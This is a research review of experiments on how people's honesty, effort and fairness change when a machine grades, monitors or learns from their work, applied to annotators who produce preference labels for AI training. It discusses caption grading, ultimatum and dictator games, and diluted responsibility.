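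The comparison cannot show that a machine receiver was responsible, because researchers collected the results in every condition. They were out of sight online, but in the laboratory they sat at the front of the room, where they could hear the coins landing. The Mechanical Turk workers were also older and more anonymous than the students, and they earned about $2 instead of $6. The laboratory sessions took place in late 2019 and the online student sessions in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns. Readers can learn a good deal from these results about how distance and anonymity affect effort, but little about how people are affected by what they believe will happen to their answers.

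### Telling a computer what one would hide from a person

The same indifference to a machine's opinion can make people more honest about embarrassing things. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that in 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California recruited 239 adults for a simulated health-screening interview. An animated character on a screen asked the questions. The researchers told some participants that the character was fully automated and others that a person was controlling it. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who thought they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and disclosed more.

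A companion paper, *It's Only a Computer* by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, separates the effect of what participants believed from the effect of what was true. A human operator controlled the character in some interviews and software controlled it in others, regardless of what participants were told. Gratch and colleagues found that participants who believed a computer was in control made less effort to manage the impression they gave. Whether a human was actually in control affected only participants' ratings of how easy the system was to use.

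This design is closer to the question about annotators than the coin experiment is. The screen and the character stayed the same, and the researchers changed only what people believed about who was there. That was enough to change how people presented themselves. However, the belief was about who was listening live, not who would use a record later. The researchers also could not check whether the extra disclosures were true. They inferred greater honesty from greater openness, which is reasonable for symptoms that people tend to hide but would not be for an insurance claim.

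Later work suggests that freedom from judgment is only part of the explanation. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) found that military service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the official health form or an anonymous version of it. An anonymous form also protects people from judgment, so the interviewer's friendly manner may have helped. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a result that points the opposite way from the 2014 findings: 22 people told more to a chatbot that researchers had introduced as a human. The sample was small and the conversations were short, so this is weak evidence against the larger experiment, but people may also open up because they feel understood.

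Outside health care, people also make less effort to please a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when they thought it was human rather than a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz found, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, that people conversed differently with a computer when they thought it was a person. Job applicants also present themselves less deceptively in some automated interviews, as the next section describes.

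### Rating a machine to its face

A more human-like interface might bring back some of the dishonesty people use to be agreeable. In the politeness experiments by Nass and colleagues, when a computer asked people to rate its own performance, their ratings were kinder and varied less, so they carried less information about what each person thought. Tourangeau (2001) discussed the similar possibility that a human-like survey interface might lead people to give answers that make them look good.

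A chatbot that ends its reply by asking "Was this helpful?" puts its users in the same position as the people Nass and colleagues tested. If users are polite to it, they will click the thumbs-up too often, and a developer who trains on those clicks will overestimate how good the replies are. The developer could avoid this by asking on a separate page that doesn't seem to belong to the chatbot.

Politeness should do much less harm when people compare two answers from the same model. If it adds half a point to the perceived quality of each answer, the difference between them stays the same, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference. Heyselaar's failure to reproduce the politeness effect with a desktop computer also reduces the concern.

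### Which feedback a machine receiver should change

In one series of experiments by marketing researchers, consumers were more likely to lie to an AI agent than to a person when the lie would gain them money, but less likely when it would make them look good. The same pattern should apply to annotators.

Raters will probably be less honest in claims that affect their pay, such as timesheets, when a machine receives them. Some of these claims, though not preference labels themselves, determine whose labels the developer trusts. If a person falsely claims a nursing qualification to get better-paid medical tasks, the reward model will learn from an amateur's choices as if they were a nurse's.

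Annotators should be more honest about awkward answers when a machine receives them. An annotator may find the crude joke funnier than the clean one, prefer the reply that flatters them, or not understand either of two answers about tax law. They have less reason to hide this from software than from a supervisor. With a person watching, many annotators might choose the respectable answer instead, and because they would all shift the same way, this would bias the data rather than add noise. For prompts about sex, illness, politics or prejudice, a machine audience may well produce better preference data than a human one.

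Most comparisons involve neither money nor embarrassment, so someone who has read two explanations of photosynthesis has no motive to misreport which was clearer, whether a person or a machine receives the answer. The greater risk is that they didn't read the explanations, and the coin-flip experiments suggest that having someone in the room prevents this better than collecting answers through a web page.

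Admitting to using a chatbot is embarrassing and can cost people their pay, so the result should depend on when they are asked. If people answer on a form before they are paid, and lose the money if they admit it, more of them should lie on the form than to a supervisor. More should admit it on the form than to a supervisor if the form is anonymous and everyone has already been paid.

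## Experiments on effort and care when a machine judges the work

The coin-toss experiments reveal little about how hard or how accurately people work for a machine, because a coin toss can't be done well or badly. Writing captions for pictures is a better test, because captions vary in quality and either a person or a program can grade them. Companies also pay annotators to write captions when they need training data for image models.

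### Captions for ChatGPT or a graduate student

In November 2024, Almog and colleagues hired 208 people on Prolific to describe 20 everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges, in 150 to 400 characters each. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Everyone knew that the judge would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions, and a line at the bottom of the page kept reminding them who the judge was.

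Each person earned $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent of captions for the same image and judge. Because a fixed share of captions won the bonus, a lenient judge would award no more bonuses than a strict one. This rules out one explanation for any difference, that people relaxed because they expected ChatGPT to be lenient.

Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions, including those written for the other judge. They gave up to 3 points on each of the three criteria, for a maximum of 9.

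| Average per caption | Written for a human judge | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People with an AI judge wrote about 10 per cent more text in about 10 per cent less time than people with a human judge, and pasted text twice as often. ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for a human, but the three graduate students who graded the captions slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. That preference came from two of the three students.

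These averages are less certain than the published tests suggest. The tests seem to treat the 4,160 captions as independent, but only 208 people wrote them, and one person's captions tend to be alike. For example, 26 people pasted text in 18 or more of the 20 rounds, and they produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. If the ChatGPT group had, by chance, about ten more of these habitual pasters than the other group, that alone would explain the gap.

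### Holding length constant

Almog and colleagues suspected that the graduate students were responding to length. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point from the students and 0.5 points from ChatGPT. They therefore estimated how the two groups would compare if their captions were equally long:

adjusted gap = raw gap − b × difference in length,

where b is the number of points that one extra character adds. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer on average. With the students' grades, the gap changes from 0.10 points in favour of the ChatGPT group to 0.10 − 0.01 × 22, or 0.12 points against it. With ChatGPT's grades, a gap of 0.27 points against that group grows to 0.38. In the full analysis, which allows for repeated captions by the same person, an AI judge lowered length-adjusted quality by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, depending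 on the grader.

After the adjustment for length, both kinds of grader agree, but the adjustment is open to question because the judge itself changed how much people wrote. For example, half the workers might be careful and half casual. Careful workers write 250 characters for either judge and get a grade of 6. Casual workers get a 4 with either judge, but write 210 characters for a human and 250 for ChatGPT. The average grade is then 5 with either judge. Yet among captions of 250 characters, those written for a human average 6, because only careful workers wrote them, while those written for ChatGPT average 5, because both groups did. Holding length constant would therefore show a loss of quality even though the judge had no effect on anyone's grade.

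Whether to adjust also depends on whether the extra text was useful. If length alone impressed the students, they gave credit for padding in their raw grades, and the adjustment corrects for that. But Almog and colleagues suggest that longer captions tend to contain more detail, which makes them more accurate. In that case, the adjustment removes credit for useful detail that people added for the AI judge and that a client who bought the captions would receive.

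Splitting the captions by whether they contained pasted text has a similar weakness, since the judge may have affected who pasted. After the split, ChatGPT still graded the group with a human judge higher for both typed and pasted captions, but the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the groups. The clearest sign of worse work is therefore ChatGPT's raw grade, which was about 4 per cent lower for the group with ChatGPT as judge.

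Preference labels would avoid the problem of length, because an annotator can't lengthen a choice between A and B. But they don't show effort the way captions do. Someone who has hardly looked at a picture will struggle to write 150 characters about it, but can choose between two answers with one click.

### Less effort, or more help from software

People judged by ChatGPT saved time mostly by pasting captions. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, and when Almog and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately, people spent similar amounts of time for either judge. They also deleted about as much text for either judge. The people who wrote their own captions therefore don't seem to have put in less effort for ChatGPT. They wrote more in about the same time, perhaps because they worked faster or chose their words less carefully.

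The students gave pasted captions higher grades than typed ones, even though pasting takes less effort. That might satisfy a developer who only wants good captions, but one who wants to know what people notice in a picture would be paying human rates for a machine's description. The same is true of preference data if annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better.

Almog and colleagues asked people how happy they felt when their judge gave them a high score, leaving the money aside. On a 5-point scale, the average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT, which fits the idea that people value a good opinion more when it comes from a person. But the researchers asked only after the work was over, so the answers cannot show that expecting praise made anyone write better.

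People may paste less when a human judges their work because they fear the judge will think badly of them. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested that fear on 450 experienced data annotators from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The annotators sorted images into categories, saw an AI recommendation after each answer, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would rate them, and Almog would use the ratings to help choose the 30 per cent invited back at double the pay. Some annotators knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

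Annotators switched in 30.5 per cent of cases when switching was private and 26.2 per cent when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy was 79.1 per cent when switching was private and 76.4 per cent when it was visible. Annotators whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. These differences appeared even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would consider only how accurately they were likely to do the same task again with the same AI assistance. Telling annotators that the specialist knew about their strong track records did not help either.

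The annotators had good reason to worry. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another and paid each according to the accuracy of their eventual partner. Even so, the workers marked people down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

Human judges can therefore make work worse when they discourage people from using a helpful tool. Both groups in this experiment had a human judge, so it does not show what happens when a machine replaces one. It does suggest that if annotators are allowed to use AI suggestions and the suggestions are good, a machine judge could improve their accuracy by making them less embarrassed to use the suggestions. If the client wants each annotator's independent opinion, that embarrassment is useful because it discourages annotators from relying on the AI.

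### Resisting an automated supervisor

The people writing captions produced more for a machine, but students produced less when they thought a machine was monitoring them, in two experiments reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024). In one, 157 students met in groups on Zoom to invent themes for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", actually an ordinary Zoom account that the researchers had set up, supposedly monitored their work. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

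Students with the AI monitor listed 6.07 attractions on average, while those with a human monitor listed 8.37, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = −0.52). When Schlund and Zitek invited comments on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the human group.

The research assistant had delivered the complaint aloud and the AI feed in writing, so the format might explain part of the difference. In a second experiment with 117 students, both monitors stayed on the call without video and sent written messages. The gap narrowed, but the AI group still listed about 20 per cent fewer attractions than the other group (6.18 against 7.74).

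Schlund and Zitek expected people to hold back because an algorithm made them feel controlled. Students monitored by the AI reported less autonomy, which accounted for their extra criticism but not for the drop in ideas. That drop remains unexplained. Some students wrote that the AI was inaccurate or stressful, so they may have ignored its complaint or found it harder to think. The researchers counted the ideas but did not grade them, so they could not tell whether shorter lists contained better ideas.

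Pay may explain why the students and the captioners responded so differently. The students received course credit or a small gift card regardless of how many ideas they had. The captioners could more than triple their earnings by writing well, and they weren't interrupted by complaints from ChatGPT. An annotator who earns bonuses for accuracy is like the captioners. One who earns a flat hourly rate and gets automated warnings about speed is more like the students, and might respond by doing less.

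Langer, König and Hemsing (2020), in *Is anybody listening?*, had 124 people, most of them German students, record spoken answers in a mock job interview. Half expected software to evaluate the recordings and half expected a person. Those who expected software gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer chances to perform. But they also reported using less deceptive impression management, which means inventing or exaggerating things to look good. Their answers may have been shorter because they put in less effort, or because they invented and exaggerated less. An annotator's written explanation might likewise get shorter without becoming less useful.

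Other researchers have found that automated control neither harms nor improves performance. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, paid 244 participants, nearly all students, to drag sliders to the middle of a line. Each worker had a manager who earned money from every slider the worker placed correctly. Either the manager or an algorithm decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum number to earn anything. Workers did better when a manager imposed the minimum, but their performance did not change when an algorithm imposed it.

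However, workers whose human manager had controlled them were less likely to entrust that manager with any money in a later game. The algorithm was also unusually simple. It imposed the minimum at random, although the workers didn't know this. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three meta-analyses of automated monitoring at work, which found more stress but no consistent gain in performance. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) provides further evidence that people don't always lose motivation when a machine is in charge.

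### What people think machines reward

People may also work as hard for a machine as for a person, but on different things. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) shows how much workers' expectations can matter. In its experiment, workers chose how much costly effort to put in, and a bonus depended on the result. In one version, a manager saw each worker's performance before deciding whether to award the bonus. In the other, the manager set the criteria in advance and a computer applied them.

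Workers chose less effort when the process was automatic. It made no difference whether the manager or chance had selected the automatic process, and workers rated both processes as about equally fair and trustworthy. But they expected the two processes to require different levels of performance for the bonus. Strobel concluded that these expectations explained the drop in effort better than resentment of automation did. If so, a platform could avoid some of the loss by telling annotators exactly what standard its software applies.

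In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants consistently judged that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied how people act on such beliefs when a machine assesses them, mostly in imagined or real applications for jobs and college places. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human.

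One of these studies included people whom nobody was assessing, whose answers suggest how participants would normally describe themselves. They averaged 5.42 on a 7-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting either assessor raised people's ratings of themselves, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

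In another study, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them. The ranking helped decide who would join a paid research pool, so participants had a reason to impress the assessor. The ranks of the analytical qualities would add up to 18 if a person ranked both kinds equally, and to less if they put the analytical ones first. The median total was 16 when the assessor was an algorithm and 18 when it was a human.

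Goergen and colleagues then changed what some participants believed about the algorithm by asking them to write down a reason why it might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor did, with a median total of 21 against 20. Participants who expected the algorithm to assess them but did not get this prompt had a median of 19. Since a sentence or two about the algorithm was enough to reverse the effect, people seem to have been responding to what they thought it would rate highly.

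Annotators with the same belief might favour the answer that is better organised or has more facts, even when they prefer the warmer one. Because they would all lean the same way, this would bias the feedback rather than add noise. The effect would probably be weaker in annotation than in these studies, because Goergen and colleagues deliberately told people little about the assessment criteria, whereas annotators have written guidelines. It would be strongest where the guidelines are vague, for example if annotators are told only to pick the "better" reply.

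### Telling lower effort from redirected effort

Each experiment's measure limits what it can detect. Schlund and Zitek counted ideas, which could show whether students did less but not whether they concentrated on something else. In the ranking task, people could move analytical qualities up the list of eight only by moving intuitive ones down, so the task could detect a change of emphasis but not a loss of effort. Goergen and colleagues asked some people about effort directly, and those facing an AI described themselves as putting in less effort and being less creative. But these were also self-descriptions written for an assessor, so people may only have been guessing that an AI would give those qualities no weight.

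Almog and colleagues measured length, time and quality, and their results contain signs that people both put in less effort and adapted to the judge. Pasting more often saved them work. They may have written longer captions to suit what they thought each judge wanted, since Almog and colleagues suggest that participants expected human graders to prefer concise writing. That expectation was wrong, because the student graders rewarded length even more than ChatGPT did.

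An experiment with preference labels could distinguish a drop in attention from a shift in attention by planting different kinds of flaw in the answers. Suppose that annotators catch 80 per cent of arithmetic mistakes and 80 per cent of tactless remarks when a person judges their work. If both figures fall to 70 per cent under a machine judge, the annotators are paying less attention. If they catch 85 per cent of the arithmetic mistakes but only 65 per cent of the tactless remarks, they have shifted their attention towards what they think affects the machine's judgement. Clearer instructions might correct such a shift.

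### Losing human colleagues

A machine can also change how people work by replacing a colleague. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019), 192 people worked in virtual assembly lines of three. Each worker had 12 seconds to add one colour to a grid pattern before it passed to the next worker. In 12 of the 20 sessions, a robot with the same average output as a human took one of the three places. People working with a robot produced about 8 cents' worth less per round, or roughly 2 per cent.

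The loss was larger for some workers when the whole line shared its earnings. On those lines, if one member was a robot, people in the middle position produced about 35 cents (around 10 per cent) more per round when a human came after them than when the robot did. When people earned only what they produced themselves, the difference was about 5 cents and could have been due to chance. People apparently worked harder when their mistakes would also lose money for the person receiving their work. But each of these lines had only one robot, so those with a human after them had the robot before them, and the experiment could not completely separate the effect of who came after from the effect of who came before.

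The published article, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), also reports that people did less when working with algorithms, especially under team pay. *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation* similarly reports that people who worked with robots took longer on their tasks, and that those who cared more about others were more productive with a human colleague.

Most annotators work alone for individual pay, so replacing one of their colleagues with software should make little difference. The result is more relevant to vendors that organise annotators into teams with a human reviewer. If the reviewer has to correct an annotator's mistakes and the two share a bonus, the annotator has a reason to take care, and replacing the reviewer with software would remove that reason.

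### When the machine learns and does not grade

A model that only learns from labels does not award bonuses, send warnings or suspend anyone, so annotators gain nothing by tailoring their work to it and have no evaluation to resent. In their last study, Schlund and Zitek found that people objected less to an algorithm when it was not evaluating them. They asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a human or an algorithm analysed some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate performance, people expected less autonomy with an algorithm (2.49 on a 7-point scale) than with a human (2.85). When the purpose was to help them improve, the figures were 3.18 with an algorithm and 3.03 with a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

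The comparison with annotation is loose, because these people imagined an algorithm that would help them learn, whereas annotators help a model learn. But if being evaluated is what people dislike, they should object less to a model that learns from their work than to one that judges it.

Without a judge, however, people also lose a reason to work hard. The captioners knew that ChatGPT could give them an extra dollar for a good caption. Annotators who are paid a flat rate and whose work nobody checks earn as much for a careless label as for a careful one, and the same would be true if a human used the labels without checking them. A study that compared a human who grades the work with a model that only learns from it would therefore exaggerate the effect of the machine.

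Most commercial annotators work through batches that mix gold questions, which a machine uses to grade them, with items used to train a model. If they can't tell which items are gold questions, they have to treat every item as though it will be graded, and the findings about machine judges apply to all their labels. If they can tell, the findings apply only to the gold questions, because annotators know that the labels used for training aren't graded.

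Vendors can also tell annotators that a person will check some of the work. Goergen and colleagues tested a similar message by telling one group of applicants that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision. The median total in the ranking task was 18 with an AI assessor, 19 with both and 20 with a human alone, so adding a person reduced the change in behaviour but didn't remove it.

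Annotators may adapt to a machine without being told that one is involved. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based test from a recruitment company. The company had not said who or what assessed the test, but applicants tended to suspect an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions said they had adjusted their behaviour slightly more. Annotators who are told nothing about their audience would therefore make a poor comparison group, because many would assume that a machine was judging them.

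## Experiments in which people know their choices train an AI

Annotators whose labels only train a model gain nothing from its approval, but they can influence how it will behave. Two groups of researchers have studied what people do when they know they have this influence. Both used games in which people divide money, because the amount someone gives up to make an AI fairer shows how much they care about its fairness.

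### Turning down money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, the money is divided that way. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player receives anything. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* reports that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and that responders tend to reject offers below 30 per cent. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8.

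In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people would reject unfair offers more often if their responses were training an AI. They recruited participants on Prolific, and each played 24 rounds as the responder to an offer for dividing $10. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. The partner was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the other half. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. They told the other 103 about the follow-up session but not about any training.

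People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, by about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic). The two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The effect of this belief therefore depended on whether the offer was fair (F = 8.97, p = 0.003).

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. If every amount came up equally often, a participant saw four offers each of $1, $2 and $3, worth $24 in total. That averages $1 a round over 24 rounds, so rejecting all of these offers reduced the bonus by 5 cents on average. Rejecting them could also increase later earnings, because the bonus rate rose to 15 per cent in the follow-up session. At that rate, an AI that had learned to offer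 $5 instead of $2 would raise its trainer's bonus by 45 cents.

In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues tested whether participants were thinking of their own later earnings. They told 127 people that they would meet the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would meet it, and told 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group, by roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the two (p = 0.69). Both also accepted fewer offers of $4, which counted as fair. Participants apparently gave up money to make the AI fairer even when only other people would benefit.

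Participants in both experiments showed no detectable difference in how they responded to offers from a person and offers from an AI. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people with an AI partner made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games, including the ultimatum game. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have felt little about partners whom they saw only as anonymous outlines. Even so, those participants changed their behaviour when a machine was learning from them, an effect that could not have been detected by varying only who made the offers.

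### A webcam on the screen

The researchers told the groups different things and also showed them different screens. In every round, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and the webcam then stayed in the corner of the screen while they read the offer. The control groups saw neither the picture nor the words.

Seeing a picture of a camera 24 times might make people feel watched, and people who feel watched may want to look principled. Research on pictures of eyes gives this explanation only weak support, since such pictures have had no consistent effect on generosity. But the camera picture came with a statement that the answers were being used. That statement may also have led participants to guess the study's purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

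The second experiment does not remove this doubt, because both training groups saw the webcam. People training an AI for themselves and people training one for strangers behaved alike, as they would have if seeing it caused the extra rejections. This is the result that looks most like generosity towards strangers, but it would also be expected if participants gave no thought to who would meet the AI.

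Researchers could separate the effect of the webcam from the effect of being told about the training by showing everyone the webcam and changing only the words, so that the control group reads "Offer recorded for research". Or they could mention the training once, in the instructions, and show no picture. The abstracts of later papers by Treiman and colleagues do not mention the webcam, so they do not help separate the two effects.

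Even if the picture worked only as a reminder, it was a stronger reminder than most annotators get. The Prolific annotators described earlier, for example, read a task description with one sentence about helping to improve AI systems. An annotator who has forgotten that sentence by the tenth comparison may behave like someone in the control group.

### Lessons that last, and lessons that don't pay

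Treiman and colleagues reported five more experiments in 2024, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Participants again changed their behaviour to make an AI fair, whether or not they could benefit from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* adds that the researchers later invited participants to repeat the task and told them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had previously trained one still behaved as they had during training.

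The researchers describe this as a habit, though people may also like to be consistent with what they did last time. In either case, the webcam could still be the cause, because behavior that began in front of a picture of a camera could continue without one.

This persistence complicates tests of annotators. Having the same people label one batch for a model and another for a human reader would be cheaper than recruiting two groups. But if their behaviour carries over from one batch to the next, the test will underestimate how much it matters whom they think they are labelling for. Experienced annotators may cause a similar problem in the control group, since some will have spent years training models.

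The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, told the university that training the AI might just have brought out participants' natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by changing what the AI would do. In the earlier experiments, the AI would make offers, so someone who wanted money later had a reason to teach it that low offers get rejected. In the three new experiments, the AI would respond to offers that participants or other people made in a follow-up session. Someone who had taught it to accept $1 could later offer it $1 and keep $9. Accepting unfair offers also paid more immediately, so a selfish person had two reasons to accept them.

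Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. The result is good evidence that participants weren't acting out of self-interest, but weaker evidence that they relied on intuition, because someone who had carefully decided that AI should be fair would have rejected the same offers. It also suggests caution about formal models of strategic labelling, discussed later, which usually assume that people choose whatever best serves their goals.

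In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Treiman and colleagues cite this as a notable case of people changing their behaviour to train an AI, and note that Microsoft had to abandon the account within 16 hours. Those users were unpaid and nobody checked what they submitted, so a vendor's annotators are unlikely to behave as badly. Still, the example shows that people who know a machine is learning from them may work hard to teach it the wrong thing.

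### Supplying one per cent of the data

The participants in these experiments could easily imagine that the AI was learning mainly from them, whereas commercial annotators usually know that they are among many contributors. Economists use the term "pivotality" for how much one person's choice determines the outcome.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an online experiment with students in Frankfurt, who played the dictator game. In this game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money, and the other, the receiver, cannot refuse. Participants first earned the money by searching grids of zeros and ones for a given sequence. Each dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. One, the selfish option, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other.

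An algorithm then used the recorded choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st game, and its prediction determined what the players received for that game. The researchers also paid them for one of the first 30 games, chosen at random. The algorithm's decision therefore affected pay as much as all the dictator's own choices combined, and the dictators knew this before they started.

Klockmann and colleagues assigned dictators to four arrangements, which differed in whose choices trained the algorithm and whose money the algorithm divided. The table's last column covers only games in which the selfish option was better for the dictator and worse for the receiver.

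| Whose choices trained the algorithm | Whose money it divided | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | The dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator's alone | Another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| The dictator's and one other's | Both dictators' pairs | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator's and 99 others' | The dictator's own pair | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |

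When interests conflicted, dictators who supplied 1 per cent of the training data chose selfishly 14 percentage points more often than those who supplied all of it for their own pair, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 30 dictators. The published standard errors are consistent with a true gap of about 3 to 26 points.

The researchers also estimated how much weight dictators gave to the receiver's points. For a dictator who has more than the receiver, their model is

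value = (1 − β) × dictator's points + β × receiver's points.

This dictator will give up one point if the receiver gains more than (1 − β) / β points. The researchers estimated β at 0.394 for dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair, which puts that threshold at about 1.5 points, and at 0.253 for those who supplied 1 per cent, which raises it to about 3.

Klockmann and colleagues attribute the selfishness of dictators who supplied 1 per cent of the training data to weaker responsibility rather than a financial motive. These dictators' choices hardly affected their own payment in the 31st game, which the algorithm decided, so they might have taken more in the first 30 games to make up for it. But dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair had no influence over their own payment in the 31st game, and they were almost as generous as those who trained one for themselves.

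Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If annotators behave similarly to these participants, most of the loss comes as soon as an annotator is no longer the only source, and having ten thousand contributors instead of a hundred makes little difference. The pattern resembles social loafing, except that people took more money instead of working less.

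The researchers also asked dictators to guess how selfish an algorithm's choices would be if it were trained on other people's data. Dictators who expected more selfishness tended to be more selfish themselves. The link was strongest among those who trained an algorithm for another pair and was not statistically significant among those who supplied 1 per cent. An annotator might similarly take less care after hearing that everyone else uses a chatbot. But people often assume that others behave as they do, so the dictators' own selfishness may have shaped their guesses.

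Every dictator in the experiment knew that an algorithm would learn from their choices, and Klockmann and colleagues say they did not study the effect of this awareness. Their result is about diluted responsibility, which can occur without a machine. If a researcher read the labels of a hundred annotators and wrote a report on them, each annotator's share of the result would be just as small.

### Deciding for people who come later

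Developers sometimes try to motivate annotators by telling them that their work will affect future users. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested a similar message in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. They compared the 34 dictators who had trained an algorithm only for their own pair with 34 others who knew that their choices would also help an algorithm decide for a pair in a later session. This knowledge did not make dictators detectably more generous.

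Another 30 dictators would receive half of whatever the algorithm gave the later dictator, and they weren't more generous either. For 31 more, there was an even chance that the extra payment would instead depend on what the algorithm gave the later receiver. These dictators made more egalitarian choices and were more willing to choose the option with the larger total even when it reduced their own immediate payoff.

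Klockmann and colleagues found that the change in behaviour was larger than self-interest could justify. One of the first 30 games and the 31st game each paid in full, and the later pair's game paid half, for a total of 2.5 games' worth of money. The even chance of a swap applied only to the last half, so on average 10 per cent of a dictator's earnings depended on what the receiver got. They suggest that dictators looked beyond their immediate interests because they were uncertain about their own position. They compare the situation to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold.

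The lack of any effect from information alone is less certain. The researchers chose groups large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points, so they might have missed a smaller one. The two papers also share a comparison group. If those 34 dictators happened to be unusually generous, that would exaggerate the effect of diluted responsibility in one paper and hide an effect of information in the other. But the dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair were about equally generous, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

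### Why responders paid and dictators did not

The two research programmes' findings seem to conflict on whether people choose differently when their choices affect strangers. Responders in the ultimatum game gave up money to make an AI fairer to people they would never meet, while dictators did not change their choices when they learned that these would affect a later pair.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about it. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the algorithm, so if that knowledge made people fairer, it did so in all their groups. Slight evidence suggests that it did. Dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair gave some weight to the receiver's points even when the receiver was ahead, which Klockmann and colleagues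 describe as unusual. But the weight was small and might have been zero, and the study had no group without an algorithm for comparison.

The players also had different interests. A responder who is offered $2 is treated unfairly, and an AI that learns to make better offers will help other people in the same position. A dictator benefits from unfairness, so teaching the algorithm to be fair means teaching it to take money from dictators. Dictators became more generous when they might get a receiver's share, which suggests that people teach an AI to look after whoever they can imagine being. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some people in the 2025 experiments expected to make offers to the AI themselves and still taught it to refuse low ones.

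Responders may have felt more responsible because they did not know how many other people were training the same AI. An ultimatum experiment could test this by telling some participants that they were the only trainer and others that they were one of a hundred. If sharing the training with others affects responders as it affects dictators, the second group should reject fewer unfair offers. The result would be a better guide to annotation, where nobody is the only trainer.

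### From divided money to preference labels

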